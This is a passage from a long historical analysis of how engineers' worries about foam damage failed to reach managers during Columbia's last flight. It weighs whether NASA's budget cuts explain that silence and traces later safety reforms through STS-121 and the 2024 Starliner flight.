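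Spaceflight Now reported that the draft listed 14 recipients, while the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* put the number at ten. According to a handwritten note described by Spaceflight Now, Rocha discussed the draft's contents with engineers and managers in person. If so, more people heard his objection than the Board's account suggests.

In the Board's version, Rocha wrote that the team might not reach a confident answer "without additional images". SpaceRef's *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia* (2003) has "even with additional images", which changes the meaning. SpaceRef's wording fits the rest of the sentence better and is probably correct. Rocha was conceding that images might not settle the question, but insisting that nothing else could.

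He told investigators that he had not sent the email because he did not want to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with Shack and would defer to management. This is the clearest case from the flight of someone holding back a serious worry, and he did not cite money or the launch schedule. He was only partly silent, because his managers already had his view in writing, including an email on the morning of 22 January in which he named the carbon panels as one of the most critical places for damage.

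The next day Conte offered to try to get the pictures through mission operations. According to the Board, Rocha declined because he thought the Shuttle Program's managers would still have to agree, and Conte and a colleague then took his concern to Cain on their own initiative. A later NASA presentation instead describes the approach to Cain as a second attempt made at Rocha's request, which makes Rocha look more persistent. The emails from the time do not settle which account is right, but Cain's answer is the same in both.

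### The briefing on 24 January

On 23 January, before the team had finished its analysis, flight director Steve Stich wrote to Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike, in case a reporter asked. He told them that experts had reviewed the film and there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

At 7:00 the next morning, the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The presenters went through five damage scenarios, mostly involving tiles. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its tested range, but they still concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight.

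An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team from memory, without the charts. A manager had already told the meeting that the crew knew there were "no concerns". McCormack mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it hit, but said the analysis did not show that heat could burn through the wing. He also said he saw no problem if the foam had hit the carbon panels.

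The Board noted that nobody asked a technical question, though Ham asked what McCormack meant by significant tile damage. He answered that Columbia could have lost an entire tile. She then asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and he said it would. Schomburg agreed, but some people listening by telephone could not hear him. The official minutes, which Ham signed, left out the whole discussion.

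The short summary left out much of the engineers' doubt but did not reverse their conclusion. On 26 January, after talking to two Boeing analysts, Rocha wrote that the last case also showed no threat to the flight. He complained that Ham had wrongly been left thinking the analysis was already complete. The next day a manager at Johnson asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed with the findings, and all said yes. Most of Johnson's structural engineers still wanted pictures but had given up trying to show that the pictures were mandatory.

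### Tire tests after hours

Carlisle Campbell, who was responsible for the shuttle's landing gear at Johnson, was still worried on 27 January. He contacted Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley center in Virginia. They feared that heat entering the wheel well could burst two tires and discussed whether the crew should bail out instead of landing.

The two men wanted to test such a landing in a simulator at NASA's Ames center in California. At first they ruled it out because the Mission Management Team had not asked for the work. Astronauts were using the simulator for training, so the engineers arranged to run the tests after hours. The next day, Daugherty asked Campbell whether there was "any more activity today on the tile damage" or whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best."

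The simulations showed that a crew could survive a landing with two flat tires, but it would be very dangerous. Daugherty sent the encouraging results to a wide group at Johnson, including Rocha. He shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few engineers. The Board criticized him for this and for assuming that he could not interrupt the astronauts' training.

The tests could not have saved Columbia, because they concerned a landing that the orbiter never reached. Still, the emails show engineers pursuing a safety worry without organizational backing. They had the skill and initiative to run the tests, but nobody in charge of the flight had requested them, and the results never reached those in charge.

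### The safety staff and the last days

Safety staff attended meetings of the Debris Assessment Team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them "passive" in all three. The Debris Assessment Team's safety representative came from Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor that supplied NASA with safety staff, and agreed with the team's analysis.

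On 22 January, Michael Card, a safety manager at headquarters, learned of the possible request for pictures. He called Mark Erminger, a safety official at Johnson, who said he had heard that the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem within its past experience. United Space Alliance had originally classified it as out-of-family, which meant it needed closer attention. Card also spoke to O'Connor, who said he would leave the decision to the shuttle's managers. Neither official tried to get the pictures.

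O'Connor may have made this decision because he believed, as most managers did, that the foam strike was routine. His decision is hard to explain by low rank or fear for his job. He was NASA's most senior safety official, he had challenged the foam rationale in October, and in 1996 he had resigned as head of the shuttle program after losing an argument over safety.

On 28 January a safety contractor in mission control asked whether any safety staff had been involved in declaring the strike harmless. The contractor was told that one staff member had been involved and agreed with the analysis. This was only the second mention of the strike in the safety console's log, and nobody followed it up. The next day Card discussed the Defense Department's offer of pictures with Readdy, who gave them low priority because the Mission Management Team had already decided that the strike was not a threat.

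The management team met for the last time on 31 January. The strike came up once, when Page said NASA would rush the crew's film of the tank to Marshall after Columbia landed.

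## 2003 to 2005: did budget cuts teach engineers to stay quiet?

In its main report, published in August 2003, the Board argued that decisions about money, some of them made in Washington years earlier, had helped to keep engineers' worries about the foam from the people running Columbia's flight. The Board documented the cuts thoroughly and also documented the failed requests for pictures. It had much less evidence that the cuts had taught engineers to keep safety concerns to themselves, and other explanations fit most of what the engineers said and did.

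### The Board's argument

The argument runs through several chapters of the Board's report and has five steps:

1. The White House and Congress gave NASA less money than its plans required, and NASA kept the plans. Budget records document this.
2. NASA saved money by cutting shuttle staff and giving contractors more of the work, including safety checks. Workforce counts and contracts document this too.
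3. The safety offices lost people and still depended on the programs for money, so they could not independently challenge the programs' judgments. The Board documented the dependence, but its workforce table did not count safety staff separately.
4. Employees saw the cuts and the overtime and took them as a sign that efficiency and the schedule mattered most. The Board mostly inferred this.
5. As a result, worries about the foam stayed among the engineers who had them. Emails and transcripts show where the worries stopped, but the Board inferred the reason.

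The Board's argument about what employees concluded takes up one paragraph of the chapter that compares Columbia with Challenger. It wrote that downsizing can "scarcely go unnoticed by employees" and conveys that efficiency is an important goal. It added that working evenings and weekends to meet the Node 2 date "sent a signal to employees that schedule is important". The Board thought that these pressures, together with the slogan "faster, better, cheaper" and the cuts to safety staff, made efficiency "a strong signal and safety a weak one".

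The paragraph quotes no employees, and its only footnote cites two works of social theory published before the cuts began, Mary Douglas's *How Institutions Think* (1987) and Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The Board had better evidence elsewhere, in its interviews about the Node 2 date and in the finding by McDonald's team in 2000 that the workforce had received "a conflicting message". But the interviews were mostly about the schedule, and McDonald's team was describing the shuttle workforce in general. Neither source includes an example of someone who kept quiet about a danger because of the cuts.

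The Board also wrote that the mixed message affected people's decisions "without them even realizing it". In this account, an engineer may never become worried enough to have anything to say, whereas an engineer who has learned that warnings get no backing knows why they are keeping quiet. The Board's account is plausible but very hard to test, because people could not describe in an interview an influence they had not noticed.

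Later research gives the idea some support. Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied how NASA recognizes near misses, which are failures it narrowly avoided. According to Meridian Magazine's *This weekend marks 11th anniversary of Space Shuttle Columbia disaster* (2014), Madsen and colleagues found that people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over other goals, such as efficiency. This finding concerns whether people notice a danger, and someone who notices one may still decide not to mention it.

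In its chapter on the shuttle's budgets, the Board asked whether the budgets set by the White House and Congress had threatened safe operation, and answered, "There is no straightforward answer." White House budget officials and the congressional committees had thought they were providing enough money, and NASA headquarters had agreed until Goldin warned of a launch crisis in 1999. The Board concluded that by Columbia's last flight the program was "operating too close to too many margins".

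Three chapters later, the Board wrote that the past decisions of national leaders had "set the Columbia accident in motion". The chapters in between do not contain enough new evidence about money to justify this much stronger claim. They show what the engineers and managers did, but not whether a larger budget would have changed it.

### Missing tests

Tight budgets could also have kept engineers quiet by leaving them without evidence. The Debris Assessment Team could not show that Columbia was in danger partly because NASA had never tested what foam would do to a carbon panel. The Board wrote that NASA had spent its money and time on the problems it considered serious, and foam was not one of them. A safety office with its own money and engineers might have run the test years earlier, giving the team a result to show managers.

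This is a more convincing link between the cuts and the flight than the idea that engineers had learned to stay quiet, because it does not depend on what anyone privately thought. Its weakness is that foam had been damaging orbiters since 1981, and NASA did not run the test before the cuts either, when the shuttle had much more money. A larger budget would have helped only if someone had thought the test was worth paying for.

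### How foam became normal

Vaughan had explained in her 1996 book on Challenger why engineers might not see a danger. In a process she called the normalization of deviance, people gradually accept as normal results that violate the original design requirements. It starts when something unexpected happens, such as damage that the designers had ruled out. Engineers study it, decide the vehicle can tolerate it, and recommend flying again. When the damage recurs, they compare it with the earlier damage instead of the requirement. If it is a little worse and the vehicle still returns safely, the worse damage becomes part of their experience too. The Board compared this growing body of experience to an elastic waistband.

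This can happen without anyone hiding anything or breaking a rule, because each decision looks reasonable to the people making it, especially in a program where every flight produces anomalies. The evidence at NASA was also confusing. After a flight with foam damage, several might have none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The loss of a very large piece looked like a freak event, and small pieces came off so often that this seemed normal.

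For foam, the process began before the first launch. NASA's designers expected the forces of flight to damage some of the heat-resistant tiles, so the agency budgeted from the start for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, staff already regarded tile damage as a maintenance matter.

Vaughan applied the theory to both accidents in *System Effects*, her essay in a 2005 collection on Columbia edited by the management scholars William Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun. She proposed "structural secrecy" as the explanation, meaning that the way NASA divided up its work hid the seriousness of a problem from the people who were supposed to oversee it. Senior reviewers relied on the projects for their engineering analysis, and the safety offices could not run their own tests. She rejected the familiar explanation that people keep bad news from their superiors, which she called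 individual secrecy, because everyone at NASA knew that O-rings eroded and that foam came off.

Vaughan also noted that before Challenger, engineers had written a series of memos about the O-rings, and had grown more worried as the erosion got worse. The foam had "no such paper trail, no worried engineers". This makes it harder to argue that budget cuts silenced people during the 1990s, since there is little evidence of worry to silence. Frightened engineers might have avoided writing anything down, but NASA staff put plenty of other complaints on paper in those years, including some addressed to the president.

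NASA also stopped flying when it thought a problem could destroy the shuttle. The Board wrote that NASA had halted launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults, a cracked part in a support assembly, and trouble with the liners of the ducts that fed the main engines. NASA grounded the fleet in the summer of 2002 despite the tight budget and the Node 2 date. These delays would be hard to explain if the cuts had taught engineers that no safety concern would get backing. They make more sense if concerns got backing when they fell into a category that NASA already regarded as dangerous.

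Much of the silence about foam would therefore probably have occurred even with full budgets. But money is also part of Vaughan's explanation. She argues that tight budgets and political demands had turned NASA into a "culture of production", in which meeting the schedule was part of doing the job properly. NASA would delay a launch for a clear threat, but not to study a minor problem that the vehicle seemed to be surviving. In her view, tight budgets did not create the belief that foam was harmless, but they made people less likely to check it.

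The shuttle's earlier success may explain both the cuts and the complacency. Vaughan points out that a run of safe flights made the cuts look justified. In a history of its engineering practices, NASA (2013) similarly described a cycle in which cutbacks and overconfidence together cause failures, and the failures bring back attention to safety. If success encouraged Washington to cut the shuttle's budget and also convinced engineers that foam was harmless, the cuts and the complacency would have coincided even if the cuts had no effect on what engineers said.

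Vaughan's agreement with the Board should not count as independent support, because she worked on its staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. In Newswise's *Space Shuttle NASA Expert Author of Challenger Disaster Book*, she named an inadequate budget and cutbacks among the parallels between Challenger and Columbia. In her later essay, she wrote that the Board had presented evidence that schedule pressure "directly impacted" how managers dealt with the foam strike, but the Board had said only that the pressure might have done so.

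### Rank and meetings

Some engineers were worried but held back, and several explained why. The night before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places joined the teleconference about the cold weather. Engineers at Thiokol first recommended a delay. After a private discussion in which only managers voted, the company reversed its position. A Marshall official then asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

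Engineers who still objected testified later that their managers' authority had intimidated them. They said they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and that they lacked the numbers to argue further. Other people on the call kept useful information to themselves because the O-rings were not their specialty or they had not worked on them recently. None of these reasons involved the budget.

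The Board found much the same during Columbia's last flight. When Ham asked the Mission Management Team whether anyone had more to say, engineers from the Debris Assessment Team stayed silent. According to the Board, they lacked quantitative data and felt intimidated by Ham's position and the conclusions she had already stated. After the accident, reporters asked the landing gear engineers at Langley why they had not taken their concerns to the Shuttle Program. They answered that people "need to stick to their expertise". Rocha gave a similar reason for not sending his email.

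Rank also affected how much proof people had to provide. The Board thought managers in Houston may have paid less attention to the early warnings from Kennedy and Marshall because those centers had less influence over the flight. Schomburg, the tile expert, worked in the more prestigious Shuttle Program office, and managers accepted his opinion on the carbon panels without data or analysis, while engineers with less standing had to produce calculations.

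These habits exist in organizations with plenty of money. The Board observed that people with little power find it intimidating to contradict a leader or a group, even when someone encourages them to speak. But it also tried to connect the habits to NASA's finances. During the Apollo program, it argued, managers had deferred to the technical judgment of working engineers. As money tightened in the 1970s and NASA relied more on contractors, the Board argued, procedure and the chain of command replaced that deference.

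If that history is right, tight budgets did help to silence engineers, but over decades. Engineers had already become quieter before Challenger, so the cuts of the 1990s could at most have made the problem worse. Apollo is also a doubtful example of openness. NASA dropped its formal risk analysis because the predicted deaths might have damaged public support, even though its funding peaked in that era at almost 4 percent of the federal budget.

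### A threat that might have been nothing

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School and several colleagues, who also contributed to the 2005 collection, described the foam strike as an ambiguous threat, a sign that may or may not mean harm is coming. People tend to respond to such threats by waiting and looking for reassurance, because a false alarm is embarrassing and there is no clear emergency yet. Edmondson and her colleagues thought an organization should instead briefly act as though the threat were real and quickly try to find out whether it is.

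Three days into Columbia's flight, John Young, who had walked on the Moon and was NASA's longest-serving astronaut, asked an engineer about the foam. According to ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture*, he was told, "Don't worry. There's nothing. It didn't hit it." He later regretted not pushing harder. This is one man's recollection, but Young had enough standing to question anyone at NASA, and he stopped because he received a confident but wrong answer.

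Managers were also given a firmer answer than the evidence supported. Vaughan wrote in *NASA Revisited* that they decided "without adequate data" that the strike would only mean repairs after landing. More money would have made it easier to investigate a doubtful sign, since an organization with spare engineers and time loses less by checking. But looking at Columbia's wing needed few engineers and little time, and managers turned down the pictures without finding out what they would cost.

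Hindsight makes all of this look clearer than it was, because people who know the outcome, as accident investigators always do, tend to overrate how obvious the warnings were. The Board tried to guard against this. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared shuttle launches before Challenger to Russian roulette. The Board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff had not seen the foam or the O-rings that way.

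The same bias can affect the argument about money, because Columbia was lost after a decade of cuts and it is natural to trace the accident back to them. Between Challenger and Columbia, 87 flights returned safely, many of them after the steepest cuts. No comparable inquiry searched those flights for engineers who raised a concern and got what they asked for. Vaughan makes the related point that any mistakes prevented by the reforms after Challenger tend to be overlooked once there has been another accident.

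Garcia, McDonald and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had criticized the cuts years before the accident, so hindsight cannot explain all the criticism of them. These early warnings are good evidence that the cuts weakened NASA's safety checks, but weaker evidence about the foam, because it was not their main concern.

### Critics of the Board's theory

In its chapter on organizational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on academic theories of safety and compared NASA with three organizations that managed high risk successfully. One theory came from research on high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. The researchers asked what these organizations had in common, including how they treat people who report problems.

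Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, argued that the Board had misread and misapplied this research. They concluded that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been, and could not become, high-reliability organizations. They proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

The criticism is reasonable because the shuttle was an experimental vehicle that flew only a few times a year and did something unexpected on every flight. An organization that repeats a well-understood task every day has far more chances to learn what normal looks like. Its staff may find it easier to speak up because they can recognize trouble. If so, the comparison does not show that NASA's engineers would have been as outspoken with more money or better leaders. But the criticism does not weaken most of the Board's evidence, including the reduced inspections at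 Kennedy and the safety offices' dependence on the programs.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticized both this research and a rival theory that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex systems. They argued, among other things, that these approaches confuse reliability with safety. A part or a person is reliable if it does its job correctly every time, but a system can be dangerous even when every part and person in it is reliable. More inspectors at Kennedy would probably have caught more faulty work, but they would not necessarily have asked whether properly applied foam could break a wing.

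The word "culture" is also vague. In *NASA Cultures*, part of a volume on the history of spaceflight, the political scientist Todd La Porte called it a "slippery concept" with a "high degree of operational ambiguity", though he and the other contributors still found it useful for lack of anything better. The vagueness matters because the Board used culture to link budgets to engineers' silence, and anyone testing that link has to decide what to measure.

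### The 2004 staff survey

NASA tried to measure its culture a year after the accident. It advertised for a contractor on 16 December 2003, asking for proposals by 6 January, and later extended the deadline by ten days. Vaughan found the rushed deadline ironic because NASA was trying to fix a culture of deadlines. NASA chose Behavioral Science Technology (BST), a safety consulting company, and gave it 30 days to assess the agency and write a plan.

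BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) reported the results in March. BST had invited all NASA employees and the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to fill in an anonymous online questionnaire. It reported response rates of 45.2 percent for NASA and 14.4 percent for the laboratory. The NASA figure may be a little high, because BST gave the same number for the Stennis center alone, only three of the ten NASA locations had higher rates, and Vaughan later put the rate at 40 percent. BST checked for bias by comparing the respondents with NASA's workforce and early answers with late ones, and found few differences.

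The questionnaire asked about "mission safety", which covered harm to people, hardware and the mission itself. BST grouped its standard questions into 11 scales and compared NASA's scores with those of 222 other organizations that had an interest in improving safety. A percentile of 62 means that NASA scored higher than about 62 percent of them. These six scales bear most directly on whether people speak up:

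| Scale | What it measured | NASA's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching others | Whether workers would raise safety with a coworker | 98 |
| Reporting | Whether employees report incidents and deviations | 97 |
| Safety climate | Whether the organization values safety | 78 |
| Management credibility | Whether managers are honest, consistent and fair | 77 |
| Upward communication | Whether people feel able to raise safety concerns with those above them | 62 |
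| Perceived organizational support | Whether the organization cares about employees' needs and interests | 46 |

BST thought perceived organizational support mattered for safety because people who feel that an organization does not value them are less willing to tell it about problems. This kind of support is different from the organizational backing that Rocha lacked.

The pattern in the table fits what happened during Columbia's flight, when NASA's engineers talked freely to one another about the foam but had much more trouble talking to the people above them. The survey did not find general silence, however. The average answer on upward communication was about 3.8 on a scale where 4 meant "agree", and NASA was above the middle of BST's comparison group. BST reached the fairly mild conclusion that people "do not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns to management".

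Other answers support the Board more directly. BST found a "clear perception" that budget constraints compromised engineering and mission safety. It also found that employees saw the largest gap between words and actions on safety among the leaders furthest above them, which is close to the Board's idea of a mixed message.

BST also interviewed more than 120 people at headquarters, Johnson and the Glenn center in Ohio. More than once, people waited until a group session had ended and then spoke privately, or left a written note, about barriers to communication. Some NASA employees were clearly still afraid to speak in front of colleagues. There may not have been many of them, since only 2.6 percent of survey respondents left out their unit, compared with a typical 8.8 percent in BST's other surveys. However, those who left it out were more negative on every scale.

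### What the survey can say about the cuts

BST broke the scores down by length of service, which allows a rough test of the cuts' effect. Employees who had joined NASA within the past five years, after the worst of the 1990s, averaged 3.26 on organizational support. Those with 21 to 25 years of service felt less valued, averaging 3.01. BST thought the upheaval of that decade might be the reason, although new employees in any organization may be more enthusiastic. The two groups scored almost the same on upward communication, 3.78 for the newer employees and 3.81 for the longer-serving ones, so those who had lived through the cuts did not report more difficulty in raising a safety concern.

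The scores by program and center do not fit the theory either. Among the 18 programs BST listed, staff who spent most of their time on the shuttle scored highest on upward communication, at 3.95, and tied for highest on organizational support. Kennedy, which had lost more than half of its shuttle civil servants since 1993, scored higher on both scales than any other center. If deep cuts had made people unwilling to speak, one would expect low scores from both groups.

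None of this can establish what happened before the accident. BST suggested that the shuttle staff's high scores reflected the attention NASA had given to communication since the Board's report. Respondents generally agreed that safety practices had improved after Columbia, so a survey in 2002 might have found much worse results. NASA had not surveyed the whole agency in many years. Surveys that Langley and Goddard ran between 2000 and 2002 both identified leadership as a weakness but did not show why.

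The accident also changed what people knew about their workplace. In November 2003 NASA held a Safety and Mission Success Week, when the centers asked employees for their views on the Board's report. A few months later, staff told BST that tight budgets compromised safety. Some may have been describing years of experience, and others may have been repeating what they had just read.

BST's survey also left out contractor employees, who made up most of the shuttle workforce, and everyone who had left during the buyouts, including anyone who had quit because NASA would not listen. Vaughan's more basic objection was that employees may not be able to see their own culture. She would have sent outside observers to sit in on meetings and talk to people over a long period.

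To test properly whether budget cuts taught engineers to stay quiet, researchers would have had to ask the same kinds of staff the same questions before the cuts and again just before Columbia's last flight. They would also have had to compare the shuttle program with programs that had kept their funding. NASA collected no such data in the 1990s.

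## 2003 to 2026: NASA's attempts to make safety independent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted future objections to reach someone with the power to act on them, regardless of why engineers had kept quiet about the foam. In 2003 the Shuttle Program controlled the shuttle's budget and launch dates, set its technical requirements, and decided when to waive them. The Board thought better procedures alone would achieve too little, so it proposed splitting these responsibilities.

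The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked for two main changes. The first was a technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would be the only people allowed to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund this group directly, and the group would not be responsible for the program's schedule or costs. The second change was to give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of all the shuttle's safety staff. NASA had rejected central funding for safety in 1990.

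The technical authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze hazards across the whole vehicle and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The power to classify anomalies is the one that might have helped Columbia. In October 2002, the managers who declined to classify the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly were also trying to meet the Node 2 date. Engineers with no stake in that date could have classified it as one if they had considered foam dangerous.

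The Board asked NASA only for a detailed plan before the next launch, so NASA could fly again before building any of this.

### Three organizations the Board admired

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took its design from three organizations that handle dangerous technology and have few accidents. One was SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to keep submarines from flooding, which began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. A manager building a submarine cannot relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the organization that owns the technical requirements and another that checks compliance. The Board called SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures" but did not explain how the program received its funding. The need for both approvals probably provides much of the protection, because a manager who is short of money cannot drop a requirement on their own.

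Naval Reactors, a joint Navy and Department of Energy program, is responsible for the nuclear reactors on the Navy's ships. Its director serves at least eight years, long enough to outlast many officials who might want quick savings. The engineers in charge of technical requirements are also responsible for safety, which is not left to a separate office. When nobody disagrees with a recommendation, managers must look for its flaws themselves. By 2003 the Navy had run its reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident.

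The Aerospace Corporation is a separate organization that the government funds to check the Air Force's space launches. Its staff follow a rocket from design onward, then send the Air Force a letter stating that they have independently verified that it is ready. In 2003 the corporation had about 2,200 technical employees and its own laboratories, so it could redo a manufacturer's analysis, which NASA's safety offices could not. The Board wrote that Aerospace was "not subject to any schedule or cost pressures". That overstates its independence, because the government pays for its work and could cut the funding.

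All three were better protected from overspending program managers than NASA's safety offices were, but Congress could still cut their budgets. The Navy's programs also had far more operating experience to learn from than NASA, whose shuttles had spent a combined total of only about three years in orbit.

The Board also credited the Aerospace Corporation's reviews with a launch failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The figures came from a 2002 briefing at the Aerospace Corporation's own forum, and the Board did not say how many launches they covered. If the lower rate came from about 100 launches, three more failures would have doubled it.

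The two groups differed in more than oversight. Commercial companies may have flown more new rockets, which tend to fail more often on early flights. The Air Force can justify months of extra testing for an expensive military satellite, while a commercial owner can insure a satellite and accept more risk. A fairer comparison would use the same rocket model with and without the Aerospace Corporation's review. Independent checking probably prevents some failures, but these figures cannot show how many.

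### What NASA built

Later in 2003 Gehman told the House Science Committee about a recent dispute over whether NASA should have sent a new crew to the space station. Senior managers had stepped in, and he did not want NASA to rely on that once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed". According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said that NASA's first ideas for reorganizing fell "significantly short of the mark". Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan testified that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem. (The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.)

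In a March 2004 plan, NASA (2004) accepted the Board's findings and gave O'Connor's safety office the agency-wide task of following up on the technical authority. By then NASA had set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which tests, analyzes and reviews technical problems for the whole agency. NASA based the center at Langley and funded it separately from the programs, so engineers with a concern no longer had to persuade a program manager to pay for a test. The foam engineers had lacked this kind of organizational backing. However, the center could only give advice, which programs could ignore.

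By early 2005 NASA had also made its chief engineer the technical authority. The chief engineer gave written warrants to senior engineers outside the programs, who ruled on requirements and exceptions for particular systems.

This arrangement lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in April 2005, replaced it with one that ran mainly through the directors of the space centers. He divided technical authority into engineering, safety and health branches, each with a chief at headquarters. The change returned technical decisions to the engineering departments, where most of the experts worked. It also gave more power to center directors, who want work from the programs so that they can keep their staff employed.

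NASA's later rules for managing space projects require it to pay the people who hold technical authority from outside the budgets of the projects they judge. This deals with much of what GAO criticized in 1990, although it may not cover the analysts who do calculations for those people. The rules are also weaker than the Board's proposal because a program manager who disagrees with a technical authority can appeal to higher management, and can sometimes go ahead at the program's own risk during the appeal.

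### The return to flight

NASA asked an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check whether it had carried out the 15 recommendations the Board wanted finished before the next launch. In 2005 the group found that NASA had met 12 of them. NASA had not fully met the other three, which were to stop the tank from shedding debris, make the orbiter tougher and develop a way to repair it in orbit. The group left NASA to decide whether to fly.

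Seven members thought this tally made NASA look better than it was. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, praised the workforce and agreed that many of the improvements were real, but severely criticized NASA's leaders. They wrote before the launch, so its problems did not influence their judgment.

Much of the criticism was about launch dates. After the accident NASA set 14 successive dates for the next launch, and none was more than a year away when NASA chose it. Engineers therefore kept choosing whatever they could finish in a few months, and several said they would have chosen differently if they had known they had two years. For example, NASA left a heater off a fuel-system pipe on the first tank and used a simpler fix to control ice. It later had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater. It also picked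 sensors for inspecting the orbiter in space before it knew how small a hole they had to detect.

The seven members also described how managers treated objections. In February 2005 a senior program manager told a review meeting that "items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody contradicted the remark. Ralph Roe of the Engineering and Safety Center, who had agreed to let the foam analysis wait during Columbia's last flight, formally asked for a pause to evaluate new computer models of debris damage. Managers ignored his request, though the center later carried out a limited review.

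NASA was encouraging everyone to speak up, and the seven members agreed that people were doing so. But they complained that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening". Rank and force of personality still often counted for more than analysis.

A lack of money does not explain NASA's rush to return to flight. Crippen and colleagues put the cost at $1.5 billion or more and thought NASA had barely tried to control it. They suggested that better management might have left enough to upgrade other parts of the orbiter. NASA had plenty to spend on this one problem and still rushed, which suggests that a launch date can distort engineering decisions even when budgets are generous.

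Discovery took off on 26 July 2005. A piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off the shuttle's tank but missed the orbiter, and NASA grounded the fleet again.

### The launch of July 2006

The next flight, STS-121, tested whether the new arrangements could stop a launch. NASA had removed the long strip of foam that shed the large piece in 2005, but it had not redesigned the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that cover the brackets holding pipes to the tank. These could also break off. At the Flight Readiness Review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and O'Connor, the safety chief, both recorded that they were "no-go" for launch. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first.

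Griffin decided to launch anyway. He thought the official risk rating was too pessimistic, and he argued that the danger was to the orbiter, not the crew. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could stay on the space station until another shuttle collected them. He also considered the schedule, because NASA had to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010 and he expected a delay in 2006 to put more pressure on later flights.

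Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal. In a joint statement, they repeated that NASA should fix the ramps first, but agreed that the crew could return safely and said NASA was accepting the risk knowingly. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely two weeks later. The safe landing does not prove Griffin right, since a launch with a serious risk of damage will usually go well.

NASA had still become much better at hearing safety concerns, at least from senior officials. In 2003, Rocha's worries about Columbia's wing never reached the managers running the flight in his own words. Three years later, O'Connor's objection was on the launch certificate, the Administrator answered it, and the public knew about it before liftoff. But O'Connor had already resigned from one NASA job over a safety dispute and was unlikely to be intimidated, so his example is weak evidence that a junior engineer would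 have objected too.

Scolese and O'Connor were heard, but they could not veto the launch. Under the Board's plan, engineers outside the program would have independently verified the shuttle's readiness, and only they could have waived the requirement against shedding foam. They might have been able to stop the launch until NASA redesigned the ramps. NASA instead kept the final decision with the Administrator, who was also responsible for finishing the station. There is a good case for this, because someone has to weigh the risk of launching now against the risks of delay. But it also makes protection against an unsafe launch depend on the Administrator's judgment.

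The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two-thirds.

### Starliner

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid companies to carry its astronauts. In 2014 it gave Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion in fixed-price contracts, which required the companies to cover most cost overruns. Boeing's spacecraft, Starliner, first carried a crew in 2024. Thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and it lost full control of its movement until the crew and controllers restored it. NASA sent Starliner home empty, and its two astronauts returned on a different spacecraft after more than eight months on the station.

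NASA began an independent investigation in February 2025 and released the report a year later. The report described hardware failures and "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Jared Isaacman, who had become Administrator in December 2025, put much of the blame on NASA. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported his view that "limited-touch" management had left NASA without enough knowledge of Starliner to certify it confidently, and that the agency had applied insight and oversight inconsistently. McDonald's team had made a similar complaint about the shuttle's main contract about 25 years earlier.

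The report also described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant", according to Michigan Public (2026). Scientific American reported that during the flight, people outside Boeing and the NASA program that managed the contract felt especially excluded, and that some said astronaut safety was not as central as it might have been. An independent technical authority is supposed to bring in those outsiders.

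NASA also did not classify the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026, although the damage had cost about 100 times the $2 million threshold. Isaacman said that the delay was a mistake and cited internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026). Susan Helms, the chair of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, explained in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that the classification matters because it brings in investigators from outside the team involved. Helms was one of seven members who had criticized NASA's leaders in 2005. The delay in classifying the flight resembles NASA's decision about the foam loss in October 2002.

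Isaacman was criticizing decisions made before he took over, and he had flown twice on SpaceX's competing spacecraft. But the investigation began long before he arrived. Boeing thanked NASA for it and said changes in its own culture matched the findings.

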